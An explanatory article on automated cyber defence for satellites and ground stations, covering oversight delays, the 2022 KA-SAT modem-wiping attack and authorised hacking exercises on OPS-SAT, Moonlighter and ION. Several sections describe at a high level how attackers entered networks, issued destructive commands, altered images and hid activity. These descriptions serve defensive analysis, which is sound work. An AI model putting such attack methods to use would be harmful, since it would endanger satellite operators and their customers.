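# Autonomous cyber defence for spacecraft and ground stations when human oversight is delayed

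## How operators supervise a spacecraft, and what delay and bandwidth take away

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software that detects an attack on a computer system and responds without waiting for a person. It matters more for spacecraft than for most machines because operators cannot physically reach a spacecraft and must supervise it by radio, over links that are unavailable much of the time. Engineers must therefore decide in advance which defensive actions a spacecraft, or an unstaffed antenna site that serves it, may take alone and which must wait for a person.

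Suppose a satellite in low Earth orbit has just dropped below its ground station's horizon. A minute later, a transmitter that an attacker has rented further along the satellite's track sends it a command to hold its main radio at full power. The command has the right format and keys. Ten minutes later the satellite enters Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power, and the radio starts to drain the battery. Onboard software detects the command's odd timing and raises an alert, but nobody on Earth will see it for three hours, or almost two orbits.

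The scene is invented, but researchers have described attacks much like it. *Temporal Risk on Satellites* (Liu and Sun, 2026) discusses STARMELT, an attack design that pushes traffic through a satellite during eclipse so that its communications hardware cannot sleep. On the paper's five-point impact scale, which uses expert ratings rather than measurements, the same jamming attack might rate a 2 on a routine day and a 5 in an eclipse when power is critical, because a flat battery can end the mission. More worryingly, timing an attack takes little skill. Orbit data and pass-prediction tools are public, so the paper judges even "hackers for hire", the second-lowest of its seven tiers of attacker, able to forecast when a satellite is within reach.

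### The parts of the system

A space mission has a space segment (the spacecraft) and a ground segment (the control centres, antennas, networks and user terminals on Earth). Operators send instructions to the spacecraft as telecommands and receive measurements and logs as telemetry. Both need a contact window, or pass, which is a period when the spacecraft and a ground antenna can exchange data.

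In low orbit, a satellite's passes over a ground station are short. A typical Earth-observing satellite circles the planet in about 100 minutes and, according to the European Space Agency's *Downlink delay* (2015), generally has about 10 of those minutes to send its data down. The LeoDOS project's documentation page *Ground ↔ Satellite* gives 5 to 15 minutes for a pass and adds that the satellite does not come within range of a given station on every orbit, because Earth turns beneath the orbit. Satellites in near-polar orbits come within range of stations near the poles more often.

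A lot also has to happen during a pass. In *KSATlite 10 years*, Merlin describes an eight-minute contact handled by KSAT, a Norwegian company that rents out antennas. The antenna has to find and follow the satellite, the radio link has to lock, and then commands, telemetry and mission data all have to get through before the satellite sets. KSAT's network does this more than 5,500 times a day. Operators can step into a live contact, but Merlin writes that for most contacts they never need to. Because the work is automated, an alert can come down during a pass that no person is watching.

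Many antenna sites are also unstaffed. *SOK*, a survey of satellite security research (Pavur and Martinovic, 2020), notes that operators place ground stations for signal coverage, often in remote areas, and run them from a central control room. These sites matter to an attacker because a satellite's onboard equipment typically trusts whatever the ground station sends.

Onboard intrusion detection software looks for signs of attack and raises alerts, while fault protection software looks for failures, isolates them and restores a working state without help from the ground. The last resort of fault protection is safe mode, a minimal state that keeps the spacecraft powered, warm and able to receive commands until operators can intervene. According to NASA's *Fault Protection*, a statement of the agency's engineering practice, safing must secure a safe state for the hardware, an uplink and, with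 some exceptions, a downlink. To enter safe mode, the spacecraft ends its stored sequence of commands and switches off non-essential loads. NASA's software engineering handbook notes that a spacecraft in a safe state needs no immediate commands to stay healthy.

Safe mode helps make up for slow supervision when a part has broken, but it is less effective against an adversary. In the scene above, a standard low-voltage response would probably shed the radio's load and save the battery, but the attacker could then send the same command again. Abbasi, Falco and colleagues write in *Guardians of the Galaxy*, their report on a March 2025 seminar of 40 specialists, that fault protection responds to symptoms rather than causes. For some attackers, triggering safe mode would be enough, since it stops the satellite from doing its job. Pavur and Martinovic give a forced safe mode as an example of a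 denial-of-service attack.

### Three arrangements for human oversight

People can keep authority over a defensive action in three ways. Under approval, or human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Under veto, or human on the loop, the system announces an action and carries it out unless a person objects in time. Under prior authorisation, a person approves a class of actions beforehand for stated conditions, and the system carries out these pre-authorised responses on its own whenever those conditions hold. Safe mode is the oldest example of a pre-authorised response, because engineers decided years before launch that a low battery would justify switching off the payload.

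Abbasi and colleagues call direct human-in-the-loop control of cyber defence "untenable" for deep-space missions because of distance, and for very large constellations, where the number of satellites adds to the difficulty. They favour playbooks that people write in advance and software executes, with a human on the loop. This is an expert consensus, not an experimental result, and it doesn't specify how long a delay is too long for an ordinary satellite with an ordinary set of ground stations, but simple arithmetic gives a fair idea.

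### The oversight delay

The oversight delay, D, is the time from an alert on board to the arrival of a command that a human chose in answer to it:

D = W₁ + S/r + H + W₂ + 2τ

W₁ is the wait until the spacecraft can next reach the ground. S is the size of the evidence operators need and r is the downlink rate, so S/r is the time it takes to transmit the evidence. H is the time people take to decide. W₂ is the wait for a chance to send the command. The last term is twice the one-way light time, τ, because the evidence has to travel down and the command has to travel up. The formula leaves out the time to transmit the command, which is usually tiny.

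Suppose, as an illustration not based on any particular mission, that the first pass after an alert begins three hours later and lasts ten minutes. Operators need 500 kB of evidence, or 4 million bits, which takes 417 seconds (about 7 minutes) to send over a 9.6 kbit/s downlink. They then need half an hour to decide, and the second pass starts 90 minutes after the first began.

| Time after the alert | Event | Term |
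|---|---|---|
| 0 h 00 min | The detector raises an alert with no station in view | |
| 3 h 00 min | The pass begins and the evidence starts to come down | W₁ = 180 min |
| 3 h 07 min | The last of the evidence arrives | S/r = 7 min |
| 3 h 10 min | The pass ends while the operators are still deciding | |
| 3 h 37 min | The operators choose a command | H = 30 min |
| 4 h 30 min | The next pass begins and the command goes up | W₂ = 53 min |

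The total is 4.5 hours. The radio signal accounts for a few thousandths of a second of it.

The terms are not independent, so some obvious improvements do not shorten the delay. If a 3 Mbit/s link replaced the 9.6 kbit/s one, the evidence would arrive in little more than a second. The operators would then finish at 3 hours 30 minutes, which is still after the pass has ended, and the command would still go up at 4 hours 30 minutes. If instead the operators could decide within three minutes, they would catch the end of the first pass and cut the delay to about 3 hours 10 minutes. With the faster link as well, they would have most of the ten-minute pass to decide. Neither change would shorten the three-hour wait for first contact.

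The example also optimistically assumes that the operators need only one look at the evidence. If they use the second pass to ask for more, and again take half an hour to review the reply, their command waits for a third pass and arrives six hours after the alert. Half an hour may also be too low an estimate. *What is Cybersecurity in Space?* (Mattar, Piranda and colleagues, 2025) reports that many small satellites still send raw logs down for people to read, and that finding an intrusion this way can take hours.

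A delay this long rules out a timely veto as well as timely approval. For a veto to work, the spacecraft must announce an action and then wait at least as long as the announcement takes to reach the operators and their objection takes to return, which is 4.5 hours in the example. If it waits less, the operators can only review what it has already done and perhaps reverse it, so they have in effect authorised the action in advance. Which actions are safe to authorise this way depends on more than the delay.

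An engineer can log in to an unstaffed ground station within minutes while its network connection works. If an attack takes down the connection, the response has to wait until somebody reaches the site.

### Higher orbits, the Moon and Mars

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, stays over the same place on Earth, so one ground station can see it almost continuously. Both waits nearly disappear, and signals take only about 0.12 seconds each way. With the same evidence, link and team as before, the oversight delay falls from 4.5 hours to about 37 minutes, 30 of which are human decision time. An operator of such a satellite can therefore improve safety considerably through staffing and rehearsal. This weakens the case for letting the spacecraft act alone, at least for attacks that take longer than half an hour to cause damage.

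At the Moon, the one-way light time is about 1.3 seconds, still negligible compared with the time a person takes to make a decision. Supervision depends more on whether a large enough antenna is pointing the right way and whether the spacecraft is on the near side.

Mars is the first destination where distance adds substantially to the delay. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, depending on where the two planets are, so 2τ is between 6 and 44 minutes, and no human answer can arrive sooner than that. Even so, with an antenna already listening, the worst case for Mars would be about 81 minutes (44 for light, 7 for the evidence and 30 for the decision), far less than in the low-orbit example. A low-orbit satellite with few ground stations can therefore be harder to supervise than a spacecraft at Mars.

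A Mars mission does not have continuous antenna coverage. NASA's chapter on ground systems for small satellites describes the Deep Space Network, which has sites in California, Spain and Australia. In 2021 each site had one 70-metre dish and four 34-metre dishes. The network serves missions from lunar distance out to the two Voyagers beyond the planets, and each mission gets only the hours the schedule allows. Farther out than Mars, light time is again the main constraint. At 7 billion km, the distance NASA gives for the New Horizons probe, a signal takes about six and a half hours each way.

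### More antennas, relays and links between satellites

The cheapest way to shorten the waits between contacts in low orbit is to use more ground stations. A satellite in a polar orbit with stations in both the Arctic and the Antarctic passes one about twice per orbit, or roughly every 50 minutes. Operators don't have to build these stations, because companies rent antenna time by the minute. However, they do have to book ahead. Customers of Amazon's ground-station service can change a reservation up to 15 minutes before the contact, according to NASA, and in an emergency an operator also has to find an available antenna.

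Relay satellites can extend contact further, to nearly all the time, depending on the orbits. The spacecraft sends its data up or sideways to another satellite, which passes them to the ground. NASA notes that relays can deliver notice of an event in real time without prior booking, which an intrusion alert needs. On the Iridium network, for instance, a small satellite's transceiver can send a short message to as many as five destinations, including e-mail addresses. In the worked example, a continuous relay at 9.6 kbit/s reduces the oversight delay to 37 minutes, the same as in geostationary orbit.

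Using a relay satellite lowers the data rate, takes more power and has to be planned before launch. According to NASA, hardware limits current relays in low orbit to 9.6 kbit/s or less, compared with 3 Mbit/s or more for a small satellite that transmits directly to the ground. A relay in geosynchronous orbit can be ten times as far from the satellite as a ground station is. Since signal strength falls with the square of distance, the same radio then achieves about a hundredth of the data rate, and making up the difference takes far more power. NASA's Tracking and Data Relay Satellites, which serve the International Space Station and the Hubble telescope, offer hundreds of megabits per second, but only to spacecraft with equipment that can support those rates. The operator also has to fit a compatible modem before launch, so relays are not an option for most satellites already in orbit.

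Links between satellites let a constellation pass an alert along until it reaches a satellite with a station in view, but they also make every neighbour a possible way in for an attacker. Mattar and colleagues report that many such links still accept updates to routing information without strong authentication. *CLIF* (2026), a proposal for detecting attacks on these links, assumes an adversary who can place a rogue satellite in a nearby orbit to impersonate a member of the constellation, or take over a real member through its firmware or supply chain. One of the ten attacks it considers is the blackhole, in which a compromised satellite drops everything it should forward. This seriously weakens oversight because the dropped messages may include the alert. Added delay matters much less. Mattar and colleagues cite jamming that raises delays across a network from 20–40 milliseconds to 200 or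 more, which would ruin a remote-control session but make no difference to a half-hour decision.

Links between satellites create more risk when the satellites rely on each other for more than relayed messages. *Securing Satellite Link Segment* (2024) examines a group of Earth-observing satellites in which a lead craft, the mothership, supplies the others with orbital data, pointing references and manoeuvre schedules. Someone who alters those schedules could send a follower off course or into a collision. The link that lets operators respond sooner may therefore also let an attacker reach satellites that are beyond the reach of any hostile ground transmitter at that moment. Whether the link is worth this risk depends mostly on whether each satellite verifies the sender of the data it receives.

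### Judging from a summary

Operators in contact with a satellite may still be unable to see what happened on board, because the link can carry too little data. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite has four ten-minute passes a day over a slow 9.6 kbit/s link. In those 2,400 seconds it can send 2.88 MB. If the onboard computers write a 1 GB log over the same day, the satellite can send about 0.3% of it, and sending the whole log would take 347 days. A continuous relay at the same rate would carry about a tenth of the log each day, with the modem running day and night. At 3 Mbit/s, the four passes would carry 900 MB, almost the entire log, but only if the satellite sent no mission data. Pavur and Martinovic note that security data compete with the mission for storage and transmission, so it is rarely economical to keep or send complete audit logs.

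The data rate can also drop sharply when operators most need evidence. For a fault during quiet periods of a mission, one rule in NASA's software handbook requires the spacecraft, at a minimum, to send a bare radio carrier periodically. The ground can tell from the carrier that the spacecraft is still operating, but the carrier contains no log data. Many designs send more than this, but an operator who relies on full telemetry during an attack may lose it when the spacecraft enters safe mode.

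A program on the spacecraft has to select which data to send to the ground, and an attacker who controls the computer running it controls that selection. A summary that reports no problems is therefore weak evidence that the satellite is healthy, because an attacker with that control would send the same summary. A summary that reports a problem is somewhat stronger evidence, but an attacker could forge one to get operators to take the satellite out of service.

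Even telemetry that no attacker has falsified is hard to interpret. Radiation flips bits in memory, and the resulting resets and corrupted messages can look just like tampering. Pavur and Martinovic note that a ground observer often cannot tell an attack from a malfunction caused by the environment. Liu and Sun describe attackers who would exploit this by keeping their effects within the normal range of errors and timing them to coincide with solar storms.

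Part of the remedy has to be on board before launch. Abbasi and colleagues recommend logs that software can add to but not rewrite, that survive a reset into safe mode, and that can be downloaded gradually over several passes. Such a log helps only if the attacker cannot get at it, which is a reason to keep the detector and its records apart from the computer they monitor. Operators can also look for evidence that does not come from the spacecraft. Abbasi and colleagues suggest responding to a cyber alert by using telescopes and radars on the ground to check the satellite for odd physical behaviour, such as a manoeuvre or a change in its radio emissions. That would expose the radio running at full power in the opening scene, if a sensor happened to be monitoring its emissions at the time. It would not reveal a stolen key or an altered file. To find those, operators must query the spacecraft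 again, and each round of questions takes another pass.

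## The 2022 attack on the KA-SAT ground network

KA-SAT is a geostationary satellite that provides broadband to homes and businesses in Europe through small dishes and modems. On 24 February 2022, a few hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers broke into the network on the ground and disabled tens of thousands of those modems. Staff did not have to wait for a satellite pass, because a geostationary satellite is always in view of its ground stations. They were already responding to an attack when most of the modems went offline, but they could not prevent the loss.

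*Hacking the Cosmos* (2024), a report from ETH Zurich, attributes the attack to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The Ukrainian Armed Forces used the network, and according to the report, the attack kept them from using satellite communications to respond to the invasion.

### How one intrusion disabled a fleet

Viasat, the American company that owns the satellite, published the main public account, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), five weeks after the attack. The intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff connect to an internal network from outside. The intruder then reached what Viasat calls the trusted management segment and moved through it to the part that staff used to run the service. From there the intruder sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote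 key data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and the modems could no longer join the network.

Staff saw none of this at first. Investigators reconstructed the intrusion afterwards, and on the night the visible events were these:

| Time (UTC) | What staff could see |
|---|---|
| 03:02 | Several modems in Ukraine start to flood the network with traffic, which makes it hard for other modems to stay online |
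| 03:02 to 04:15 | Staff force the hostile modems offline and others take their place; the number of modems online slowly falls |
| 04:15 | Modems across much of Europe begin to leave the network in large numbers |
| About 05:00 | The wave ends; tens of thousands of modems have gone and are not trying to reconnect |

Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the satellite or used the normal process for distributing modem software. The operator could therefore have checked every software update correctly and still lost the modems to an ordinary management command.

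In later findings covered by the Turkish news report *Kaspersky modern uzay güvenliği raporu yayımladı*, the security company Kaspersky describes the attack as involving AcidRain, a wiper, or program that destroys stored data. Viasat's overview does not mention a wiper, but the two accounts are consistent if the attackers used the management commands to run it. Kaspersky also describes a successor, AcidPour, which researchers discovered in 2024 and which works on a wider range of routers, satellite modems and storage systems.

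Published counts of the damage differ. Viasat gives several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Kaspersky gives about 30,000 terminals, and the World Economic Forum's *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (2025) gives more than 40,000. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March, so 30,000 is a reasonable working figure, though some customers recovered without a replacement and others may still have been waiting for one.

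All the lost modems belonged to one consumer-oriented partition of the network. Skylogic, a subsidiary of KA-SAT's previous owner Eutelsat, ran that partition for Viasat under a transition agreement. The aircraft, ships and government customers that Viasat managed directly kept their service. The partition therefore limited the damage without anyone having to detect the attack, which no other defence did that night.

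### Seventy-three minutes of warning

Sending a command from the control centre to a modem and getting a reply took about half a second, so almost all of the oversight delay was H, the time staff needed to decide.

Staff had 73 minutes between the first hostile traffic and the mass disconnection, and they spent that time responding to the flood, which was sensible given the evidence they had. Viasat does not say whether the attackers intended the flood as a distraction, but it would have served as one, since it gave staff an urgent problem in Ukraine while the greater danger lay in the management network.

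The destructive commands were also hard to recognise. They came from inside the trusted network and used the operator's own functions, so a filter looking for malformed or unauthorised messages would have let them through. Their scale and timing might have revealed the attack, since few operators have a reason to overwrite essential memory on thousands of modems early in the morning (05:15 in Germany, 06:15 in Kyiv) and during another incident. The modems' failure to come back online was an even clearer sign, but each modem that failed to return was already lost.

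Divided responsibility probably lengthened H as well, because Viasat's staff had to work through the problem with Skylogic's. A month later, Viasat's chairman Mark Dankberg named the third party's role in operations as one of the problems (Forrester, 2022, *Viasat*). An operator that rents antennas or outsources its control centre has the same difficulty, and can reduce it by agreeing in advance who may suspend an account or halt a command.

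Staff may have had much more time to catch the intruder before 03:02. Ron Bushar of Google Public Sector, quoted in Space4Peace's *The race to defend satellites from cyberattacks*, said the attackers had planned to target the modems for about six to eight months. They may not have been inside the network for all of that time, and Viasat does not say when they first entered. But an alarm on an unusual VPN login, or on movement between network segments, would have given staff a chance to act before any modem was at risk.

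### A repair path through the broken link

Like spacecraft, the modems were remote. The operator normally fixed them over the satellite link, which the attack left them unable to use. Viasat restored some modems with over-the-air updates. For the rest, it sent replacements to its distributors, who dealt with the customers because Viasat sold its service wholesale.

Viasat found no damage to the old modems' electronics and reports that a factory reset restored them fully. It still shipped tens of thousands of replacements, which suggests that most customers could not do the reset at home. The attackers had taken about 45 minutes to cause the outage. The network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days, but Dankberg acknowledged on or shortly before 24 March that some customers were still offline. For them, the outage lasted at least four weeks.

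During the recovery, Viasat was still seeing and blocking attempts to interfere with the service, according to a Reuters report of 30 March cited in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. If the operator had restored the modems without closing the way in, the attackers could have disabled them again.

Replacement parts cannot be shipped to a satellite, so a spacecraft's equivalent of the factory reset has to be stored on board, in memory that ordinary commands cannot overwrite, and has to work without a link. A modem could also keep a protected copy of its essential data and restore it after, say, 12 hours without a connection. This would probably have brought many of the KA-SAT modems back within a day, provided the wiper could not reach the copy. If a storm or a badly pointed dish triggered the restore falsely, a customer who was already offline would lose a few saved settings.

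### Which automatic limits could have helped

Viasat withheld the technical details of its countermeasures to protect the network, so what follows is analysis rather than a report of anything the company tried. The number of modems lost, L, depends on how fast harmful commands go out and how long they continue:

L = min(N, R × T)

N is the number of modems the attacker can reach, R is the number of modems commanded per minute, and T is the time until something stops the commands. With 30,000 modems commanded over 45 minutes, R is about 670. At that rate, staff could have saved two thirds of the modems by stopping the commands after 15 minutes.

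This assumes that the commands went out steadily, which may be wrong. Viasat describes modems leaving the network over about 45 minutes, but it also describes commands running on a large number of them simultaneously. If the attackers sent every command in the first few seconds and the modems failed at different times afterwards, then stopping the attacker after 15 minutes would have saved nothing. The choice of defence depends heavily on which of these happened:

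| Measure | Modems lost if commands go out steadily | Modems lost if all commands go out at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Staff halt the commands after 15 minutes | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Software quarantines the management account after 1 minute | about 670 | 30,000 |
| Rate limit of 300 modems an hour; staff halt the commands after 2 hours | 600 | 600 |
| Staged roll-out: 100 modems first, and the rest only if those reconnect | 100 | 100 |

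The figures for each measure are invented, but the difference between the columns does not depend on them. Human intervention and account quarantine help only if they are faster than the attack. A rate limit and a staged roll-out apply to every command from the start, so they work at any attack speed and without first having to recognise an attack. The staged roll-out does better than the rate limit because it uses the clearest evidence available, whether the first modems survive, and limits the loss to one small batch.

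These limits have weaknesses too. An intruder who controls the management network could raise the limit, so something outside that network has to enforce it, such as a separate gateway or the modems themselves. A patient intruder could also stay under the limit. Disabling the fleet at 300 modems an hour would take 100 hours, which gives staff time to notice, but only if somebody is counting the modems that fail to come back online. If the delayed damage takes longer to appear than the staged roll-out waits, the first 100 modems will still look healthy when the wait ends.

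The same rate limit would also slow legitimate work. An urgent security update would take four days, leaving the last modems vulnerable until the end. On the night of the attack, Viasat and Skylogic were trying to force hostile modems offline, and a limit on all bulk commands could have blocked that effort. A better rule would limit only commands that write to essential memory and let two people together override the limit. An attacker would then need to compromise two accounts to override it.

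How much a false trigger harms customers depends on what the automatic measure stops. If software wrongly suspends a management account for two hours, the modems keep working and most customers notice nothing, although anyone who needs a repair has to wait. If it wrongly disconnects 30,000 modems for two hours, customers lose 60,000 hours of service. Suppose a real attack would keep the same customers offline for an average of ten days, or 7.2 million hours in total. If one alarm in 120 were genuine, disconnecting them would save as many hours of service as it lost, provided it always prevented the damage.

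That comparison makes automatic disconnection look better than it is. Viasat believes that the attackers wanted to interrupt service, and two hours without communications at the start of an invasion could harm a military user more than two weeks without them at another time. An attacker who knew that a traffic flood triggered disconnection could also cause the outage without entering the management network. Automatic limits on dangerous commands are therefore much easier to justify than automatic disconnection of customers.

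### The wind turbines that kept running

The outage also affected machines that had nothing to do with the war. About 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon lost remote monitoring and control but kept operating, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground*. They must have done so under local control.

The turbines could work without supervision, and their local controllers treated the cyberattack like any other broken link, so the turbines did not need to detect the attack or identify the attacker. The modems could not work independently because their only function was to connect. Designers of remote machines can often gain more by making them tolerate a lost link than by improving attack detection.

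Operators still could not have detected remotely a fault that a turbine's own controller was unable to handle, and a technician would have had to visit. Such a fault becomes more likely the longer an outage lasts. A turbine can be left until a technician arrives, but a satellite that needs regular orbital data or collision warnings from Earth can continue unsupervised only while its last instructions remain valid.

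### Poland's disconnection

In March 2025, Poland's space agency, POLSA, took the more drastic step of disconnecting its network from the internet to contain a breach and secure its data, and its operations were disrupted, according to the World Economic Forum's *Securing space tech* (2025). Disconnection works against an intruder whom the defenders have not yet located, because it cuts every outside connection at once. It would also cut off staff who relied on the network for outside e-mail or remote work, including specialists trying to help from elsewhere.

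A public agency can accept such a disruption more easily than a broadband company can. Viasat sells internet connections, so a total disconnection would have cut off its customers, which is what the attackers were trying to do. A satellite operator is somewhere in between. If its satellite makes four passes a day, a control centre that went offline for three days would miss 12 of them, unless it had a second way to reach its antennas. The satellite may be fine, but if the attacker has already sent it a harmful command, nobody will see the result during the outage.

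Automatically disconnecting an unstaffed antenna site could also lock out the engineer who would otherwise log in to repair it. Such a site needs a separate maintenance connection that the automatic response leaves open. That connection needs its own protection, because the KA-SAT intruder got in through a device meant for remote access.

### What 407 attacks say about priorities

The KA-SAT attack fits a broader pattern of attacks on ground systems. *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (Poirier, 2026) reports that researchers counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector in one year by crawling through hundreds of Telegram channels, cybercriminal forums and other open sources. None was against a satellite in orbit, according to *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite* (Maldonado, 2026), which attributes the count to ETH Zurich's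 Center for Security Studies and explains the result by the weakness of the ground segment.

The method over-represents attackers who publicise their attacks. Hacktivists announce their operations for publicity, and criminals advertise stolen data to sell it. Some of these claims are false. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on an earlier ETH Zurich study, notes that hacktivists were experimenting with fabricated or recycled data leaks. Many other attacks never become public. Victims record them as anomalies, contractors deal with them discreetly, and governments classify those on military systems, as Infosecurity Magazine points out. According to the earlier study, the true number of attacks was probably considerably larger than its count.

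Totals also vary with the method. Kratos' *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2025 Space Threat Assessment* gives roughly 117 publicly reported incidents from January to August 2025, or about 15 a month, against ETH Zurich's 34. Via Satellite's *Trawling Hacker Forums Uncovers Crucial Information on Space Cyber Attacks* describes another ETH Zurich count of 124 operations against 57 organisations, which included only operations with motives related to the war in Ukraine. The boundary of the space sector is also uncertain. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) describes hacktivists who target organisations that merely use satellites, such as an Israeli emergency authority, and suggests that such targeting could be reconnaissance for a later attack on the satellites' own systems.

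The absence of attacks on satellites among the 407 is good evidence that common attackers target ground systems, but weak evidence about states. Even if the 407 were a random sample of all attacks, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to about 0.7% aimed at satellites, or about three a year in a sample of that size. The sample isn't random, and the attackers most capable of reaching a satellite are also the least likely to discuss it on Telegram.

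Many people in the field conclude that ground defences should be funded first. Infosecurity Magazine argues that most of a space system's exposed computers are on Earth, and that an attacker who compromises the ground segment can reach the spacecraft through it. Engineers can also repair ground systems quickly, whereas a satellite's hardware is fixed at launch. In France, an assessment of 170 space companies gave them an average security score of 705 out of 1,000, below the 725 average for companies in all sectors. Antoine Hautin, vice-president of the cyber-industry association behind the assessment, says in Journal du Net's *Cybersécurité : les inquiétantes vulnérabilités du secteur spatial français* (2026) that start-ups had the main difficulties. The article describes the remote takeover of a satellite as unlikely today, though not negligible, and an attack on the ground part of the command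 chain as possible.

AIT-GUI is a NASA console that operators use through a web browser to view telemetry and command spacecraft or instruments. CYSAT, a space-security conference with its own news service, reports that NASA shelved the console after a second security fix. In November 2026, CYSAT also reported that the ground software for F Prime, NASA's open-source framework for flight software, still had no login. Software without a login relies on the surrounding network to keep out unauthorised users, much as KA-SAT's operators trusted their management network. Neither report shows that anyone used these tools to attack a mission.

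The ground-first argument is convincing for satellites already in orbit, because the ground is the part that operators can still change. It is weaker for satellites still being designed. An operator can buy a better VPN appliance at any time, but can add a protected recovery image or a separate onboard monitor only before launch. Some attacks also bypass the ground segment. CYSAT reports a flaw in a widely used satellite radio that could let attackers hijack the command links of at least 28 active missions. If an intruder takes over a control centre, their commands will reach the spacecraft with valid credentials, just as the attackers' commands reached the KA-SAT modems, and only an onboard check can block them.

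## Permitted attacks on satellites in orbit: OPS-SAT, Moonlighter and ION

None of the 407 operations in the ETH Zurich count hit a satellite in orbit, so much of the public evidence about such attacks comes from people who had the owner's permission. In 2023, a team from the defence company Thales took over functions of OPS-SAT, a small satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA). A few months later, five teams competed to hack Moonlighter, an American satellite built for the purpose. In November 2025, five student teams attacked software aboard ION, a commercial vehicle that carries other companies' satellites to their orbits.

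### How guest software took over OPS-SAT

ESA flew OPS-SAT as a laboratory where outside teams could run software too risky for an ordinary mission. The four Thales researchers were one such team and, according to Thales, started with standard access rights. ESA (2023) reports that they uploaded software that looked harmless but introduced a vulnerability, which they later exploited to reach the control layer, where experimenters cannot normally go. Thales says the attack reached the positioning system, the camera and the attitude control system, which determines where the satellite points.

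The team replaced a picture from the camera and turned the spacecraft away from its planned direction. Thales adds that the researchers could mask chosen areas in the satellite's images and that they hid their activity from ESA.

The exercise does not show whether operators who had not been warned would have noticed anything wrong with the pictures. ESA's staff knew in advance what would happen, so they did not have to find the attack in the telemetry, and neither account mentions an alarm. They had let the team rehearse on an identical copy of the satellite at the mission control centre. They also supervised the tests and kept positive control, meaning the rightful operator's assured ability to command the spacecraft.

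Recovery was straightforward because the attack stayed in the satellite's working memory, which ESA reset afterwards, returning the software to a known state. ESA had designed OPS-SAT so that operators could always do this, because even a well-meaning experiment might crash it. Hostile code in permanent storage could have survived the reset, and an ordinary satellite may lack a reset this thorough. ESA says the team's method no longer works.

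### Ten minutes at a time on Moonlighter

Hack-A-Sat is a contest run by the US Air Force and Space Force. Teams solve security problems to obtain "flags", pieces of data that prove they succeeded. More than 700 teams entered the 2023 qualifying round, and five reached the final. That final, held in Las Vegas in August, was the contest's first to use a satellite in orbit.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *HAS4 Rules* (2023) awarded points for challenges on the ground and in space. The rules banned flooding attacks on other competitors and any tampering with the contest's infrastructure. If the Moonlighter satellite wasn't ready, the organisers could switch to a simulated one. Payload's *Moonlighter's second act to test cyber tech in orbit* reports that in one space challenge, teams tried to break into the satellite to get at locked scripts.

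The main constraint was contact time. Captain Kevin Bernert of the Space Force says in IT Brew's *Hackers compete to break into the Space Force's Moonlighter satellite* (2023) that each pass over a ground station gave about ten minutes of line of sight. All five teams shared only a handful of passes during the final, as Kratos reports. The organisers chose five finalists partly because passes were scarce. They didn't know the pass times until a week before the contest, which Bernert says affected its design.

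Most of the work therefore took place while the satellite was out of reach. Teams solved ground-based problems, prepared commands for the next contact and submitted them to the operations staff, who reviewed them well before the contact began. A team whose commands failed had to wait for another pass. A real attacker with one antenna would have no reviewer but would face the same wait, and so would have good reason to upload a program that can finish the attack without further commands.

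The organisers operated Moonlighter themselves to keep it working, so no team had a spacecraft of its own to defend. In the previous year's final, each of seven teams had to attack, operate and defend a simulated satellite while managing its battery and pointing. Moving the contest into orbit made the target more realistic but removed much of the defence, so the simulated final was probably more relevant to the study of autonomous defence.

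### Sixty-three passes with ION

D-Orbit, the Italian company that operates ION, held its contest with ESA's support. Mhackeroni, the team that had won on Moonlighter, wrote the challenges. The rules on ESA's *Ctrl+Space CTF* page limited entry to students. Finalists could attack only the systems specified in each challenge, through interfaces supplied by the organisers and during scheduled contact windows. They could not bring antennas. As in Las Vegas, they worked on ground challenges between contacts, and the organisers had a simulation ready in case the satellites were unavailable.

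D-Orbit (2025) reports that the three-day final used three ION vehicles and 63 passes. The teams had far more contacts than the Moonlighter finalists. They ran 15 exploits in orbit. Some challenges required teams to compromise a simulated ground station and then use it to take control of software on the satellite. D-Orbit kept the contest environment isolated from the vehicles' commercial mission.

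The company's head of product and space security, Davide Avanzi, gives its main lessons in Via Satellite's *Capture-the-Flag in Space* (2026). Operators should improve their view of what happens on board so that they can understand events that occur while a spacecraft is out of contact. They can then add autonomous defences. Encryption alone is not enough, and operators shouldn't trust a component just because they installed it, since an attacker may have already compromised the supplier. One hardware challenge showed how a compromised component could take control of other functions.

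This advice is sensible, but the contest did not test the part about autonomous defence. D-Orbit does not describe any automatic defender that tried to stop the students, and its aim was to raise awareness, not to find real flaws in its vehicles. It also does not report how many attempts failed, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the 15 exploits.

### Data altered before anyone reads it

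The OPS-SAT exercise showed that hostile code can reach a satellite in an upload that looks harmless. Once on board, the code can act between contacts with the ground. Neither ESA nor Thales says which steps of the attack took place out of contact, but replacing a stored picture does not require a link. In the earlier low-orbit example, such code would have had 4.5 hours to act before the operators' first considered command arrived.

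The exercise also showed that an attacker can change data before the satellite sends it. Encryption and digital signatures do not help if the satellite applies them after the change, because they then protect the altered image on its way to the ground. Signing images inside the camera would help, provided the compromised computer could not access the camera's key.

Physical effects are harder to hide than altered files. If a satellite turns away from its planned direction, its solar panels may produce less power and its signal may reach the ground more weakly. Hostile software can falsify the power readings, but operators measure the signal with their own equipment. Slow effects are easier to disguise. *SatBleed* (Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite radios, describes how spyware could conceal its power use by altering battery telemetry to look like natural ageing.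 It also suggests that spyware could hide in a backup computer, which operators expect to be switched off. The researchers did not test these scenarios on a satellite.

The best way to check images is to compare them with another source. Suppose an attacker alters one image in a hundred, and operators compare randomly chosen images with those from a different satellite. If they check 20 images, they have about an 18% chance of including an altered one, and they would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. They would do better to focus on places that somebody has a reason to hide, such as a military base, but they have to guess which places those are.

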